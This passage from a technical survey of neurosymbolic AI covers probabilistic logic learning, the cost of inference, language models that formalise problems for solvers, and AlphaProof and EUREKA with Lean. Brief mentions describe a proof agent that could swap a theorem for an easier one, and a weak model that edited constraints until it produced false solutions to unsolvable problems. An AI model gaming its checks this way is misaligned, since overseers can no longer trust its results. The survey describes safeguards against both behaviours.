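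Keeping the modules separate also lets developers replace one without rebuilding the other. Tsamoura and Michael (2020), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, criticize most earlier systems for either restricting the rules to forms that fit into a network or giving up classical logic for continuous truth values. Their framework treats both modules as black boxes. The network only has to produce outputs and learn from examples, and the symbolic module only has to reason forwards and backwards.

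*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) took advantage of this by replacing the framework's Prolog rules with a list of if-then rules in which later rules override earlier ones. The system starts with an empty list and a random network. In each generation, it tries out new rules, trains the network under each version of the list and keeps a version that performs well. In 150 runs on 30 hidden rule sets, the median accuracy was close to 100%. The rules were simple, and none built on another's conclusion. The method also needed far more computation than an ordinary network of similar accuracy.

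Separate reasoning is also easier to inspect. If a system outputs 12 as the sum of images of a 5 and a 6, a user can see that the network read the 6 as a 7 and can correct that one symbol. Marra and colleagues point out that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain why the network misread the 6.

### From images to an answer

In Tsamoura and Michael's framework, a prediction takes three steps. With two images of handwritten digits to add, they might go as follows:

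1. The network outputs a probability for each possible digit. For the first image, it gives 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 2. For the second, it gives 0.3 to 1 and 0.7 to 2.
2. A translator turns these numbers into facts. The simplest translator picks the most probable digit for each image, so the facts are "the first image shows 1" and "the second image shows 2".
3. The symbolic module combines the facts with its rules and deduces that the sum is 3.

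The answer to an input x is deduce(T, r(n(x))), where n is the network, r the translator and T the set of rules.

Picking the most probable digit discards information, which can change the answer. Suppose the network gave 0.55 to 1 and 0.45 to 2 for both images. The translator would pass on two 1s, and the answer would be 2. But a sum of 2 has a probability of only 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30, whereas a sum of 3 can arise in two ways and has a probability of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50.

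DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this problem by passing on the probabilities themselves. It extends a probabilistic logic programming language with neural predicates, logical statements whose probabilities a network supplies. Digit addition needs one neural predicate, Digit(image, number), and one ordinary rule:

Sum(X, Y, Z) if Digit(X, A) and Digit(Y, B) and Z = A + B

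The program treats the ten digits as mutually exclusive outcomes for each image. To find the probability of a sum, it adds up the probabilities of all the readings that produce it. This is weighted model counting, the same operation that semantic loss uses. With the original probabilities, there are four possible readings:

| First image | Second image | Probability | Sum | Probability once we know the sum is 3 |
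|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 3 | 0.42 / 0.54 ≈ 0.78 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 3 | 0.12 / 0.54 ≈ 0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 4 | 0 |

The sum is therefore 3 with probability 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. (Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two readings are independent, which not every neurosymbolic system does.)

### From the correct answer to a training signal

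The training data contain only the sum, so the symbolic module has to use abduction, which means inferring which facts would explain an observed outcome under the rules. For a sum of 3, it finds the four pairs from (0, 3) to (3, 0). Tsamoura and Michael's basic method joins all the explanations with "or" and trains the network with the semantic loss of the resulting formula. If the digits are mutually exclusive, the formula holds with probability 0.54, and the loss is −ln 0.54, or about 0.62.

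This gets around the difficulty that an explicit symbol blocks gradient descent. The probability of the correct sum is

P(sum = 3) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(b), over all pairs (a, b) with a + b = 3

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two images. The rules determine which pairs appear in the formula, but they do not depend on the network's weights. Once the list of pairs is fixed, the probability is an ordinary sum of products, which changes smoothly with the network's outputs. It makes no difference whether the program that produced the list is differentiable. For single digits there are only 19 possible sums, so the system can work out all 19 lists in advance and never run the reasoner again during training.

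DeepProbLog reaches the same kind of formula by collecting every proof of the query "the sum is 3". It compiles the proofs into a circuit of additions and multiplications, then sends gradients back through the circuit to the network. In the example, the derivative of ln 0.54 is 0.7/0.54 ≈ 1.30 with respect to the probability that the first image shows 1, and 0.3/0.54 ≈ 0.56 with respect to the probability that it shows 2. Training therefore raises the first image's probability of being a 1 and lowers its probability of being a 2, because the second image is probably a 2.

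Abductive learning, which Wang-Zhou Dai and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains the network on a single reading of the images, corrected where necessary. In the example, the network's best guesses, 1 and 2, already add up to 3, so they become the labels. If the correct sum were 4, the method would hide one of the guesses, say the first, and infer from the rules that it must be 2. This works with any reasoner, since the network receives only ordinary labels, but the chosen reading can be wrong. If the sum is 3 and the images actually show 2 and 1, the network trains on two false labels.

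Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, keep all the explanations and weight them by their probabilities. Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for learning when some quantities are unobserved. It alternates between two steps:

- The expectation step computes the posterior, which is the probability of each reading once the sum is known. The first image gets the label "78% 1, 22% 2", whereas the network's own output was 60% and 40%. The second image gets "22% 1, 78% 2" instead of 30% and 70%.
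- The maximisation step treats these labels as fixed and trains the network towards them by gradient descent.

The gradients never pass through the reasoner, but Seibt and colleagues prove that they equal the gradients of the usual method as long as the posterior is exact. For the first image, the derivatives are 0.78/0.6 ≈ 1.30 and 0.22/0.4 ≈ 0.56, the same as before. The advantage of EM-NeSy is that it can use any program that can estimate the posterior, including one that can't be differentiated efficiently.

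All these methods depend on an informative label. For example, if the label were only that the first two digits add up to a third handwritten digit, the network could satisfy it by reading every image as 0.

### How well the systems learn

Tsamoura and Michael compared their framework with DeepProbLog, abductive learning and NeurASP, which connects networks to a different kind of logic program. They trained each system on 3,000 examples in ten separate runs. The table shows average accuracy, with training time in seconds, for five of the tasks.

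| Task | Tsamoura and Michael | DeepProbLog | Abductive learning | NeurASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in a 2×2 grid of digits | 91.7% (531) | 88.4% (1,035) | 75.5% (1,524) | 89.5% (356) |
| Arithmetic, 3 symbols | 95.0% (472) | 93.4% (1,649) | 69.7% (1,903) | 27.5% (125) |
| Arithmetic, 5 symbols | 92.2% (900) | timed out | 6.1% (2,440) | 18.2% (217) |
| Finding whether a path exists, 6×6 grid of road signs | 97.2% (2,576) | timed out | timed out | timed out |
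| Chess, 3×3 board | 94.1% (3,576) | not supported | 0.3% (9,436) | timed out |

In the chess task, the board holds a black king and two white pieces, all represented by images of digits. The label indicates only whether the king can move, is stalemated or is checkmated. DeepProbLog could not be tested on this task because its language did not readily support integrity constraints, such as the rule that two pieces cannot share a square.

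Where DeepProbLog finished, it was about as accurate as Tsamoura and Michael's framework but slower. Abductive learning did badly when a label had many possible explanations, probably because it trains on only one of them. When Tsamoura and Michael told the systems which squares were occupied, which rules out most explanations, its accuracy on chess rose from 0.3% to 44.3%. (A score near zero on a question with three answers seems odd, but a misread board can break the constraints, in which case the system gives none of the three.)

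EM-NeSy's experiments support this explanation. On sums of four-digit numbers, a version that trained only on the most probable reading averaged 33.4%, compared with 92.5% for the version that weighted all the readings.

Tsamoura and Michael also tried a compromise that keeps only the explanations closest to the network's current prediction. It cut the training time on chess from 3,576 to 2,189 seconds, and final accuracy was only slightly lower, at 92.7%. But after 1,000 training steps, its accuracy was 51%, compared with 74% for the full method, because a network's early predictions are too random to be useful for choosing explanations.

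The winning system's developers made these comparisons and wrote the rules to make reasoning fast. Abductive learning is also trained so differently that its number of training steps is not directly comparable.

Seibt and colleagues tested much longer sums. The middle column below gives results for a system that uses the same inference method as EM-NeSy but sends gradients back through it. A-NeSI trains a second network to approximate the reasoning.

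| Digits in each number | EM-NeSy | Gradients through the reasoner | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% (1.3 min) | 92.2% (2.2 min) | 93.3% (25.8 min) |
| 15 | 74.9% (2.0 min) | 72.8% (7.9 min) | 55.9% (57.6 min) |
| 100 | 9.2% (8.5 min) | 11.6% (36.3 min) | failed |

As the proof implies, the first two methods are about equally accurate, but EM-NeSy trains up to four times as fast. At 100 digits, it also reduces peak memory use from 91 to 36 gigabytes. Errors in reading digits can explain the low accuracy at 100 digits, even if the reasoning is correct. If a network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, it reads all 30 digits of two 15-digit numbers correctly about 74% of the time, but all 200 digits of two 100-digit numbers only about 13% of the time.

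### The cost of exact inference

Two four-digit numbers have 10⁸ possible readings, and a 9×9 Sudoku grid has 10⁸¹ if each cell can hold any of ten digits. Checking one reading is easy, but exact inference has to add up the probabilities of all the readings that give the right answer. This task, called weighted model counting, is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No known method can do it quickly in every case. Abduction is also hard, as Tsamoura and Michael note, because even deciding whether an explanation exists is NP-hard, and counting the explanations is #P-hard.

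These are worst cases, though, and many problems have structure that makes them easier. A program that adds long numbers column by column only has to track the carry, not every combination of digits. With a program written this way, Derkinderen and colleagues' system took 6.1 milliseconds per batch for ten-digit numbers, compared with 5.2 for one-digit numbers. They caution that such a shortcut does not exist for every problem. Marra and colleagues argue that hardness results should not be used to make a blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale. That seems right, but somebody has to find the structure, and the measured gains from general-purpose remedies are more mixed.

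**Circuits and GPUs.** Compiling the rules into a circuit, as DeepProbLog does, means that much of the work only has to be done once. Evaluating the circuit then takes time proportional to its size, which can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. In *DPNL*, Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) found that DeepProbLog learned to add two-digit numbers well but timed out on three-digit numbers.

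KLay, a method from 2025, rearranges a circuit into layers that a graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate in parallel. Derkinderen and colleagues used it to rebuild DeepProbLog. The time per query, including the network but not the compilation, was:

| Digits in each number | Original DeepProbLog, CPU | New version, CPU | New version, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 ms | 0.041 ms | 0.0015 ms |
| 3 | 132 ms | 2.4 ms | 0.15 ms |
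| 4 | – | 196 ms | 54 ms |

For two-digit numbers, the new version is about 23,000 times as fast on the GPU. It is already about 850 times as fast on an ordinary processor, partly because the original handles examples one at a time, so most of the gain does not come from the GPU. Even on the GPU, a query takes about 350 times as long with four digits as with three.

**Sampling.** The simplest way to estimate a posterior is to draw readings at random from the network's probabilities and keep those that give the correct answer. This would keep 54% of the samples in the example with a sum of 3, but would almost never keep any for a large Sudoku. Seibt and colleagues therefore tested a version that weights each sample by the share of the constraints it satisfies.

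On the task of finding the path with the lowest total weight across a 12×12 map from the game Warcraft, the sampling version reached 98.8% accuracy after 7 minutes of training. A-NeSI reached 99.0% but took more than 7 hours. On 30×30 maps, sampling was unreliable, averaging 69.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points. I-MLE, which repeatedly calls an exact solver on slightly altered inputs and learns from the differences between its answers, scored 93.4% with a deviation below one point, but took almost 4 hours, compared with 8 minutes for sampling. Sampling scored 53.3% at telling valid 9×9 Sudoku grids from invalid ones, barely better than guessing.

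**Learned approximation.** Emile van Krieken and colleagues published A-NeSI in 2023. Its second network learns to estimate the result of the reasoning from examples that the symbolic program generates. In Valentin and colleagues' tests on eight-digit numbers, A-NeSI's reasoning took 0.014 seconds per training example, compared with 1.9 seconds for the only version of DPNL that finished. Accuracy was about 70% for A-NeSI and 72% for DPNL. However, A-NeSI gives no bound on how far its estimate is from the true probability.

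A-NeSI's accuracy also depends heavily on the amount of training. On four-digit sums, its best variant scored 65.8% when tested by Valentin and colleagues and 93.3% when tested by Seibt and colleagues. Valentin and colleagues used a short training schedule to keep the systems comparable, and they say their result reflects how much A-NeSI learned from limited training rather than the best it can do.

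**Lazy search with bounds.** DPNL does not list every reading before it starts calculating. It fixes one digit at a time and asks a subprogram, called an oracle, whether the digits fixed so far already settle the answer. If the first digit is 5, for example, a good oracle can rule out a sum of 3 without considering the second digit. The search keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability, which start at 0 and 1. In the example, it might proceed like this:

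| Reading checked | Gives a sum of 3? | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), probability 0.42 | yes | 0.42 | 1 |
| (1, 1), probability 0.18 | no | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| (2, 1), probability 0.12 | yes | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| (2, 2), probability 0.28 | no | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The search can stop at any point, and the true probability always lies between the bounds. After two readings, the midpoint is 0.62, which can be off by at most 0.20 and is actually off by 0.08.

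On four-digit sums, the full search reached 83.2% accuracy and took 6.1 seconds of reasoning per example. Stopping early reached 82.7% in 0.27 seconds. On 9×9 Sudokus, the full search timed out, but stopping early scored 75.7%, against 72.3% for A-NeSI. Both started from a network that could already read digits, so these figures are not comparable with the 53.3% for sampling.

Stopping too early is much worse than stopping late. On 4×4 Sudokus, DPNL scored 53% with a limit of 0.06 seconds per puzzle and 88% with 0.08 seconds. Results on eight-digit numbers varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

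Another of Valentin and colleagues' tests is a reason for some caution about all these benchmarks. The task was to identify plant species from a leaf's margin, shape and texture, which have only 120 combinations. DPNL with exact inference scored 80.8%, while DeepProbLog, which is also exact, scored 43.3%. Two exact methods with the same rules and the same network would compute the same probabilities, so the difference presumably comes from the training settings or the implementation. REINFORCE, which treats the rules as a black box and learns by trial and error, scored 79.6% in less time than DPNL. Exact inference seems to help little on a problem this small.

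### Proposals for a common language or interface

It is hard to tell why one system beats another when each has its own language and software. Derkinderen and colleagues propose DeepLog as a common layer between the languages people write rules in and the circuits that computers evaluate. DeepLog implements De Smet and De Raedt's definition of neurosymbolic inference.

In DeepLog's main example, an alarm should go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates the probability b of a burglary from a video, and another estimates the probability e of an earthquake from a seismic sensor. DeepLog represents the rule as a formula and a choice of how to evaluate it. With probabilities, the formula becomes b + (1 − b)e, so b = 0.3 and e = 0.2 give 0.44. With Gödel fuzzy logic, in which "or" takes the larger of the two values, the same formula gives 0.3.

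Switching between the two takes only a few lines of code, so researchers can test one design choice at a time, as in the comparison of separate rules with rules in the loss at the start of this section. On sums of two-digit numbers with a separate program, probabilities gave an accuracy of 95.6%, Gödel logic 36.5% and Łukasiewicz logic 0%. Derkinderen and colleagues attribute the failures to vanishing gradients, the problem that van Krieken and colleagues had found in fuzzy operators. However, DeepLog does not yet automatically turn any given formula into an efficient circuit.

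ULLER, a 2024 proposal, offers one language for writing down knowledge and lets each system interpret it in its own way. This is convenient for users who want to try several systems, but the same rules can mean different things in different systems. DeepLog does the reverse, letting people write in different languages and standardising the calculation.

Pryor and Getoor (2025), in *Neural-Symbolic Architectural Axioms of Integration*, propose a common vocabulary instead of software. Their main distinction is close to the one that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb drew in 2020. In "catalyst" integration, one side serves to build the other, as when KBANN turns rules into a network, or when an algorithm extracts rules from a trained network. In "interface" integration, both sides keep running and exchange information. Pryor and Getoor divide interfaces by what the network supplies:

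- In a variable interface, it supplies values for the symbolic module's variables, such as fuzzy truth values.
- In a parameter interface, it supplies numbers that control the symbolic module, such as the probabilities in DeepProbLog.
- In a structure interface, it supplies the formulas themselves, as when a language model writes a problem in logic for a solver.

These categories are useful for describing systems, but "axioms" is a strong word for them because Pryor and Getoor derive no results from them. They admit that the list is not exhaustive and that one of the catalyst categories, read broadly, could include many ordinary networks.

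They also write that a non-differentiable symbolic module requires a sampling-based interface, with training by methods such as reinforcement learning. This is too strict, because Tsamoura and Michael's framework and DPNL both train a network with exact gradients, without sampling or a differentiable reasoner. Marra and colleagues list the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the field's common misconceptions.

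## Language models that write formal statements for solvers and proof checkers

In DeepProbLog and similar hybrids, a programmer writes the rules, and the network only supplies facts, such as which digit an image shows. A language model can also write the rules. Given a problem in English, it writes formulas, code or a proof, and a symbolic program runs or checks the result. Pryor and Getoor call this a structure interface. Marra and colleagues consider solvers and proof checkers already central to developing the strongest models, which use them to answer questions and to get feedback during training.

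### From a word problem to an answer

Consider a small scheduling problem: "Ann, Ben and Cara each give a talk on a different day from Monday to Wednesday. Ben speaks the day after Ann, and before Wednesday. Who speaks when?" The first step is formalisation, the translation of the problem into a formal language. A model might use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy every rule. If it numbers the days 1 to 3, its first attempt might include these lines:

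| Code | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| `1 { assign(P,D) : day(D) } 1 :- person(P).` | Each person gets exactly one day |
| `:- assign(P,D), assign(Q,D), P != Q.` | No two people share a day |
| `:- assign(ann,D), assign(ben,E), E != F+1.` | Ben speaks the day after Ann |
| `:- assign(ben,D), D >= 2.` | Ben speaks before Wednesday |

A line that starts with `:-` forbids the combination that follows it. The last two lines contain mistakes, so the model and the solver need several exchanges:

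1. The solver returns an error message, because nothing in the third line gives F a value.
2. The model replaces F with D.
3. The solver runs the program and reports that it has no solution. The last line forbids Tuesday as well as Wednesday, so Ben would have to speak on Monday, and Ann cannot speak the day before that.
4. The model changes the 2 in the last line to 3.
5. The solver returns `assign(ann,1)`, `assign(ben,2)` and `assign(cara,3)`.
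6. The model translates this back into prose: "Ann speaks on Monday, Ben on Tuesday and Cara on Wednesday."

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes such pipelines as three mappings: from English to a formal problem, from that problem to a formal answer, and from that answer back to English. The solver's guarantee covers only the second mapping. If the last line had forbidden Tuesday alone, the solver would have returned a correct schedule for the wrong problem, without an error message.

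The model only has to describe what a valid schedule looks like, not work out how to find one. *SatLM* (2023) suggests that this is easier than writing a step-by-step solving procedure. In one test, a language model wrote the formulas but then solved them in words, without a solver. It still scored about eight percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, on both word problems and puzzles about family relations.

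### What the solver sends back

The simplest repair loop sends the model its own formulas and the solver's error message. *Logic-LM* (2023) also includes examples of common mistakes and their remedies, and repeats the process until the errors stop or it reaches a revision limit. This would fix the undefined F in the example, but not the wrong number in the last line, because a program with no solution can still be well formed. *VERUS-LM* (2025) therefore adds a second step that checks whether the formulas can all be true together.

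If they cannot, there are two possible explanations. Either the model translated the problem wrongly, or the problem really has no solution. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, helps the model to tell these apart by sending it a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. The method tries deleting each constraint in turn and keeps the deletion if the rest still conflict. In the example:

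- Without "no two people share a day", there is still no solution, so this constraint goes.
- Without "Ben speaks the day after Ann", there is a solution, so this one stays.
- Without the faulty version of "Ben speaks before Wednesday", there is a solution, so this one stays too.

The model then receives only the last two constraints, with instructions to correct any that misstate the problem and to leave both unchanged if they are faithful. If it changes neither, the system reports that no solution exists.

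Sarkar tested this on 77 problems, 14 of which had no solution. With the stronger of two models, cores barely helped. The system handled 65 problems correctly without repair, 68 with plain error messages and 69 with cores. The same model got 76 right by reasoning in words without a solver. All 12 failures without repair were in duty scheduling, where the constraints have to count workers across shifts, and cores fixed four of these.

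The weaker model benefited much more. Given plain error messages, it often kept editing its constraints until the solver found something, and so produced solutions to 79% of the problems that had none. With cores, the rate fell to 7%, or one problem in 14. Sarkar attributes the difference to the cores, but the version with cores also included the explicit reminder that a problem may have no solution, which could account for part of the improvement.

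Solver feedback helps only if the model can interpret it, which *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes is mainly a strength of larger models. For smaller models, the paper splits formalisation into two stages, first choosing the predicates, such as `assign`, and then writing the formulas, so that an early mistake is less likely to cause later ones.

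### Ruling out ill-formed statements in advance

Constrained decoding prevents some errors. Before the system picks each token, a separate program works out which tokens the formal language's grammar allows next and sets the model's probabilities for all others to zero.

Suppose the model has written `:- assign(ben,D), D` and gives probability 0.5 to `is`, 0.3 to `>=` and 0.2 to `<`. The grammar does not allow `is` here, so the system removes it and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Chiatti and colleagues class this technique with shields because it makes invalid output impossible rather than just unlikely.

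The guarantee covers only the rules in the grammar. An ordinary grammar would have allowed the undefined F in the example, since a variable may appear in that position. It would also have allowed the wrong number.

Filtering one token at a time can also distort the relative probabilities of the model's valid outputs. Suppose a model starts with `ben` 90% of the time, usually to write an English sentence, and with `:-` 10% of the time, always followed by a valid rule. The grammar allows `ben` because a fact can start that way. If only 1% of the outputs that start with `ben` are valid, then about 92% of the model's valid outputs start with `:-`. But the filtered model still starts with `ben` 90% of the time, and the filter then forces what would usually have been an English sentence into the form of a fact.

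### AlphaGeometry

In the scheduling example, the solver could find the answer alone once it had the right formulas. Many geometry proofs also need something the problem does not mention, such as an extra point or line. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, in which a language model proposes these constructions and a symbolic engine does the deduction.

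A simple case is the proof that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. The engine applies its rules to the known facts until it can derive nothing new. It has not reached the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the new point. AB = AC, BD = DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so they have the same three side lengths and therefore the same angles. The angles at B and C are equal.

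On harder problems, the two alternate until the engine reaches the goal or the system runs out of time. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong, because the engine makes every deduction.

Human proofs in a suitable formal language were too scarce to train AlphaGeometry, so its developers generated their own. They drew random diagrams, had the deduction engine derive everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. If the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful construction. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method.

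### AlphaProof

AlphaProof extends the idea to other areas of mathematics and also uses the symbolic program to train the network. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learns from Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof.

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. For example, if the goal is "Q and P", one tactic splits it into two goals, Q and P. AlphaProof's network receives the known facts and remaining goals as text, then suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the promising tactics in Lean, gets back the new goals or an error, and continues from the most promising partial proofs.

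The network learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises it according to the outcome of its attempts. Each tactic subtracts one point, so short proofs score best. When a proof splits into separate goals, only the longest branch counts. A proof with two branches of four tactics each therefore scores −4, while one with branches of two and five tactics scores −5, despite using fewer tactics in total. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage splits into goals of similar difficulty.

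This kind of training needs many problems, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. Even a mistranslated statement is a usable exercise, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it, and Lean checks the result. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

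When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof also trains on variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions. The table shows the share of test problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation per problem.

| Computation per problem | High-school competitions | International Mathematical Olympiad, without geometry | Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
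| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. But AlphaProof used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search to gain its last 15 to 17 percentage points on the two harder tests.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution, and experts had formalised its problems by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model generated hundreds of candidate answers,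 and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

### General-purpose models and Lean

By 2026, a general-purpose model could do better on such problems without AlphaProof's specialised training. In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, to Lean. The model reads and edits a proof file, tests possible steps in Lean and revises them based on the results. If it gets stuck, a new conversation starts from the saved file and notes.

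EUREKA proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, the collection from which AlphaProof's Putnam test came. The average cost, including failed attempts, was $0.17 per problem at DeepSeek's list prices. EUREKA also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and five of the six from the 2026 Olympiad, while three other systems solved all six Olympiad problems. On 24 recent competition problems, restarts raised the number solved from five in the first recorded run to 22 in total.

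Because the model can edit the file, it could replace the theorem with an easier one. A separate program therefore confirms that the original statement is unchanged, rejects gaps and unapproved axioms, and has the kernel check the proof again. Lean took only about 9% of the running time and the language model 86%, whereas symbolic inference is often the bottleneck in the probabilistic systems of the previous section.

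The same method works for software. EUREKA proved 850 of 866 statements about program correctness, and in 77 of these tasks the model wrote the program as well as the proof. It also disproved ten of the remaining statements, one of which was missing a necessary condition.

A formal language can only express what somebody has defined in it, and this is still a practical limit. EUREKA proved 97% of graduate-level problems about random processes that used existing definitions, but only 72% of those about objects missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Earlier, geometry problems went to another system instead of AlphaProof for a similar reason.

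These systems now also produce new mathematics. Ganguly and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AlphaProof Nexus, in which an agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic loop of writing and checking solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss started from a human-prepared plan for dimension 8 but worked from the original paper for dimension 24.

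### Easy to instruct, hard to question

Chiatti and colleagues observe that it is much easier to put knowledge into systems like these than to find out why the network made a suggestion. Users can state what they know in the symbolic language, but the choice of the next step happens inside the network. This is true of AlphaProof's lemmas and of AlphaGo. A user can change the rules of Go and AlphaGo will still run, though perhaps less well, but the user cannot find out from it why a particular move looked promising.

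A finished Lean proof shows why the theorem is true, but not why the network tried the steps that worked or abandoned others. In the triangle example, anyone can check that the midpoint of BC completes the proof, but the proof does not show how to think of using it.

Models that reason in words before they act give researchers a little more to examine. Ganguly and colleagues released the full text of their model's reasoning, whereas companies with closed models provide at most a summary. But about a quarter of the model's turns contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. Even when there is text, it may not reflect the computation that produced the step.

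The asymmetry does little harm if the goal is a correct proof, because the kernel checks every proof the same way, wherever it came from. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse the idea behind a proof, or to anyone using a model's suggestions in a field where no program can check them.

### Whether tool use makes a model neurosymbolic

Chiatti and colleagues count language models that use tools as neurosymbolic. In their view, writing and running programs adds explicit symbolic meaning to what would otherwise be statistical pattern completion. How much assurance this gives depends on the tool. Running a program or testing it on a few cases catches some mistakes, while formal verification can prove that the program meets its specification.

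This is compatible with the narrower point by d'Avila Garcez, one of their coauthors, that having symbols as input and output is not enough to make a system neurosymbolic. On his account, a language model that writes a Lean proof is neurosymbolic if it is connected to Lean, but not if it only writes the proof.

He is less comfortable with agents that run whatever code they generate. He traces the safety concerns about them to the unintended consequences of running code "without a formal semantics", a precise account of what the code means. This is a good reason to distinguish between tools, since Lean checks a proof against an exact statement, while a Python interpreter will run a script even if it deletes the wrong files.

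### Reading and writing hidden states

All of these systems communicate through text. A less common method connects the symbolic program to the model's hidden states, the vectors each layer passes to the next. In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) tried this on arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

Their method needs a vector that can store several symbols in a recoverable form. They give each digit and each position (ones, tens, hundreds) its own vector, and combine a digit with its position by an operation called binding:

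(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ yₖ, where k = ((i − j) mod d) + 1

Here d is the length of the vectors. In a toy version with three numbers per vector, let "tens" be (0, 1, 0) and the digit 4 be (0.9, 0.3, 0.1). Binding them shifts the digit's values one place to the right, which gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). Binding the result with (0, 0, 1) shifts them back and recovers the 4. The number 842 is then a single vector:

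hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

A program reads the tens digit by undoing the binding with "tens" and finding the digit whose vector is most similar to the result. With long random vectors, this recovers the digit's vector only approximately, but the other two digits become noise that resembles no particular digit.

For the question "What is 920 mod 895?", which asks for the remainder when 920 is divided by 895, the method works as follows:

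1. The model processes the question up to layer 17 of 32.
2. A trained encoder converts the hidden state of the last token into a symbolic vector that contains both numbers and the type of problem.
3. The program compares the problem type with those it knows. The similarity to "modulo" is 1.03, above the threshold of 0.8, so it runs an ordinary Python function on the two numbers and gets 25.
4. A trained decoder turns the answer into a hidden state. The system averages this with the original one, and the model continues from there.

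If no known type is similar enough, the program does nothing. For a question about integer division, which the encoder had not seen in training, the highest similarity was 0.57, so the model answered by itself.

The method answered more than 95% of three-digit multiplication questions correctly (counting only the last three digits of the product), while the model alone got almost none right. When the task was to square a number and then take a remainder, the method got less than two thirds correct. Python does the arithmetic, so these results mostly measure how well the encoder reads the question and the decoder writes the answer. The experiments compared the method with step-by-step reasoning and with further training, but not with the obvious alternative of letting the model call a calculator through text.

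The encoder was also fragile. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) varied the wording of the questions and used little training data. The original type of encoder, which reads the hidden state of a single token, averaged 53.6%. A small transformer that reads the hidden states of several tokens averaged 93.1% and handled longer inputs better.

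## How much logic a network can hold

In Dhanraj and Eliasmith's method, the language model passes its arithmetic to a Python function. A fully integrated system has no such function to call, so its network has to represent all the logic a task needs. Researchers have proved a good deal about which logical statements a network can represent with the right weights. They know much less about whether training finds such weights or preserves a rule already written into them.

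### McCarthy's objection

*Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987) is a commentary on an article by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who had proposed that networks model a level of thought below that of symbols. In it, John McCarthy objected that existing networks shared the "unary or even propositional fixation of 1950s pattern recognition". A unary predicate, such as "contains a stove" applied to a room, describes one object on its own.

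McCarthy's example was a network that classified rooms by their features. It could not learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, because all its inputs described a single room. Adding this concept might require building an entirely new network. The network lacked what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance, the ability to extend a representation to cover something new. He also pointed to NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud by adjusting 20,000 weights. A person who is told that Q stands for "ch" and X for "sh" in Chinese names can use the rule at once, presumably without instantly adjusting thousands of connections.

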